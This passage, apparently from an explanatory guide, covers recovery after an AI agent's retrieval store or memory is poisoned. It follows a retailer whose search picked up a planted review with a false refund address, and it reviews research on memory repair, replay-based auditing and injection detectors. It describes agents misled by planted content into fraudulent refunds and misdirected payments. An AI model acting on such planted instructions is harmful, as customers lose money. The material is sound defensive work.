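For the day-45 refund, the retailer can add an end date to the old page and repeat the 20 replays. The planted refund address takes more work, because the agent may have copied it into other records by the time anyone notices. The repair has five steps:

1. Stop the write path. The retailer takes customer reviews out of the policy search, so the attacker can't simply post another one.
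2. Quarantine the item. The harness stops retrieving the review but keeps a copy as evidence.
3. Find everything derived from it, including summaries, stored memories and cached answers.
4. Restore a clean version of each affected record.
5. Replay the affected requests without the item, and contact customers whose answers change.

Derived records are easiest to find if the harness saved the links between them. PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, uses such links but needs somebody to supply them. Without links, the retailer can search for the attacker's email address, which finds exact copies but misses a note with only an instruction to use the contact from last time.

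Agents are unreliable at cleaning their own memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted memories in 24 combinations of harness, memory software and model, then asked the agent to repair its memory without naming the false record. On average, agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but did so while keeping every memory they needed in only 56.1%. The harness made a large difference: with A-MEM as the memory software and GPT-5.5 as the model, full repair succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw and 24% in Hermes.

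An alternative is to rank suspect memories by replaying the request without them. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes each retrieved memory in turn, reruns the harmful request and measures how much the harm falls. It combines this score with a check for memories that contradict similar ones. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, deleting the highest-ranked memories cut the attack's success rate from 70% to zero. Deleting memories ranked by replay scores alone cut it to 32%.

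This result depends on how heavily the method weights its two scores. The best weighting cut the attack success rate to zero in five of six tests, but moving the weight slightly in either direction left success rates of 19% to 40%. An operator wouldn't know the best weighting in advance. The method also broke down when planted memories made up about a quarter of the store, because they supported one another. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the whole store in that situation.

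*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually reducing the influence of suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones. This suits records whose status is uncertain, but a fraudulent refund address needs immediate quarantine because it could still cost a customer money while its influence fades.

For the last step, suppose the planted review appeared in 240 saved contexts, and the answer changes in 31 of them when the retailer replays each one several times without the review (these numbers are also invented). The retailer should contact those 31 customers first. Replay can correct an answer, but it can't recover money a customer has already lost. It can also mislead if the error has changed the outside world. For example, an order record that now lists a refund will influence any new run that reads it.

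### Remedies that work against each other

Compaction, which summarises a conversation to relieve overflow, can preserve false information. If the harness compacted the conversation after the agent read the planted review, the summary may contain the false address without naming its source. Quarantining the review doesn't remove the address from that summary, so the harness has to rebuild the summary from the original history.

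Shortening a record can also remove a condition that made it safe to use. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a document contains a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. An agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it sends a supplier's payment to an obsolete account. Expiry dates would prevent this only if the memory software copied them into the record.

Ranking by recency can favour a freshly planted page, while rolling back a memory store can discard genuine recent changes. If a retailer restores the version from 1 October, it removes a record planted on the 5th but also brings back the old address that a customer corrected on the 10th. The retailer can avoid this by reapplying the genuine changes made since 1 October, if it logged them with their sources.

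Strict filters can remove needed evidence along with the attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the injection detector DataSentinel flagged every long context, including all the harmless ones, so a harness that discarded whatever it flagged would have had no context left to answer from. When the detector checked only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked as most influential, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type. A filter that deletes contradictory items can also remove needed evidence. The 30-day page and the 60-day page contradict each other, and without dates the filter may delete the wrong one.
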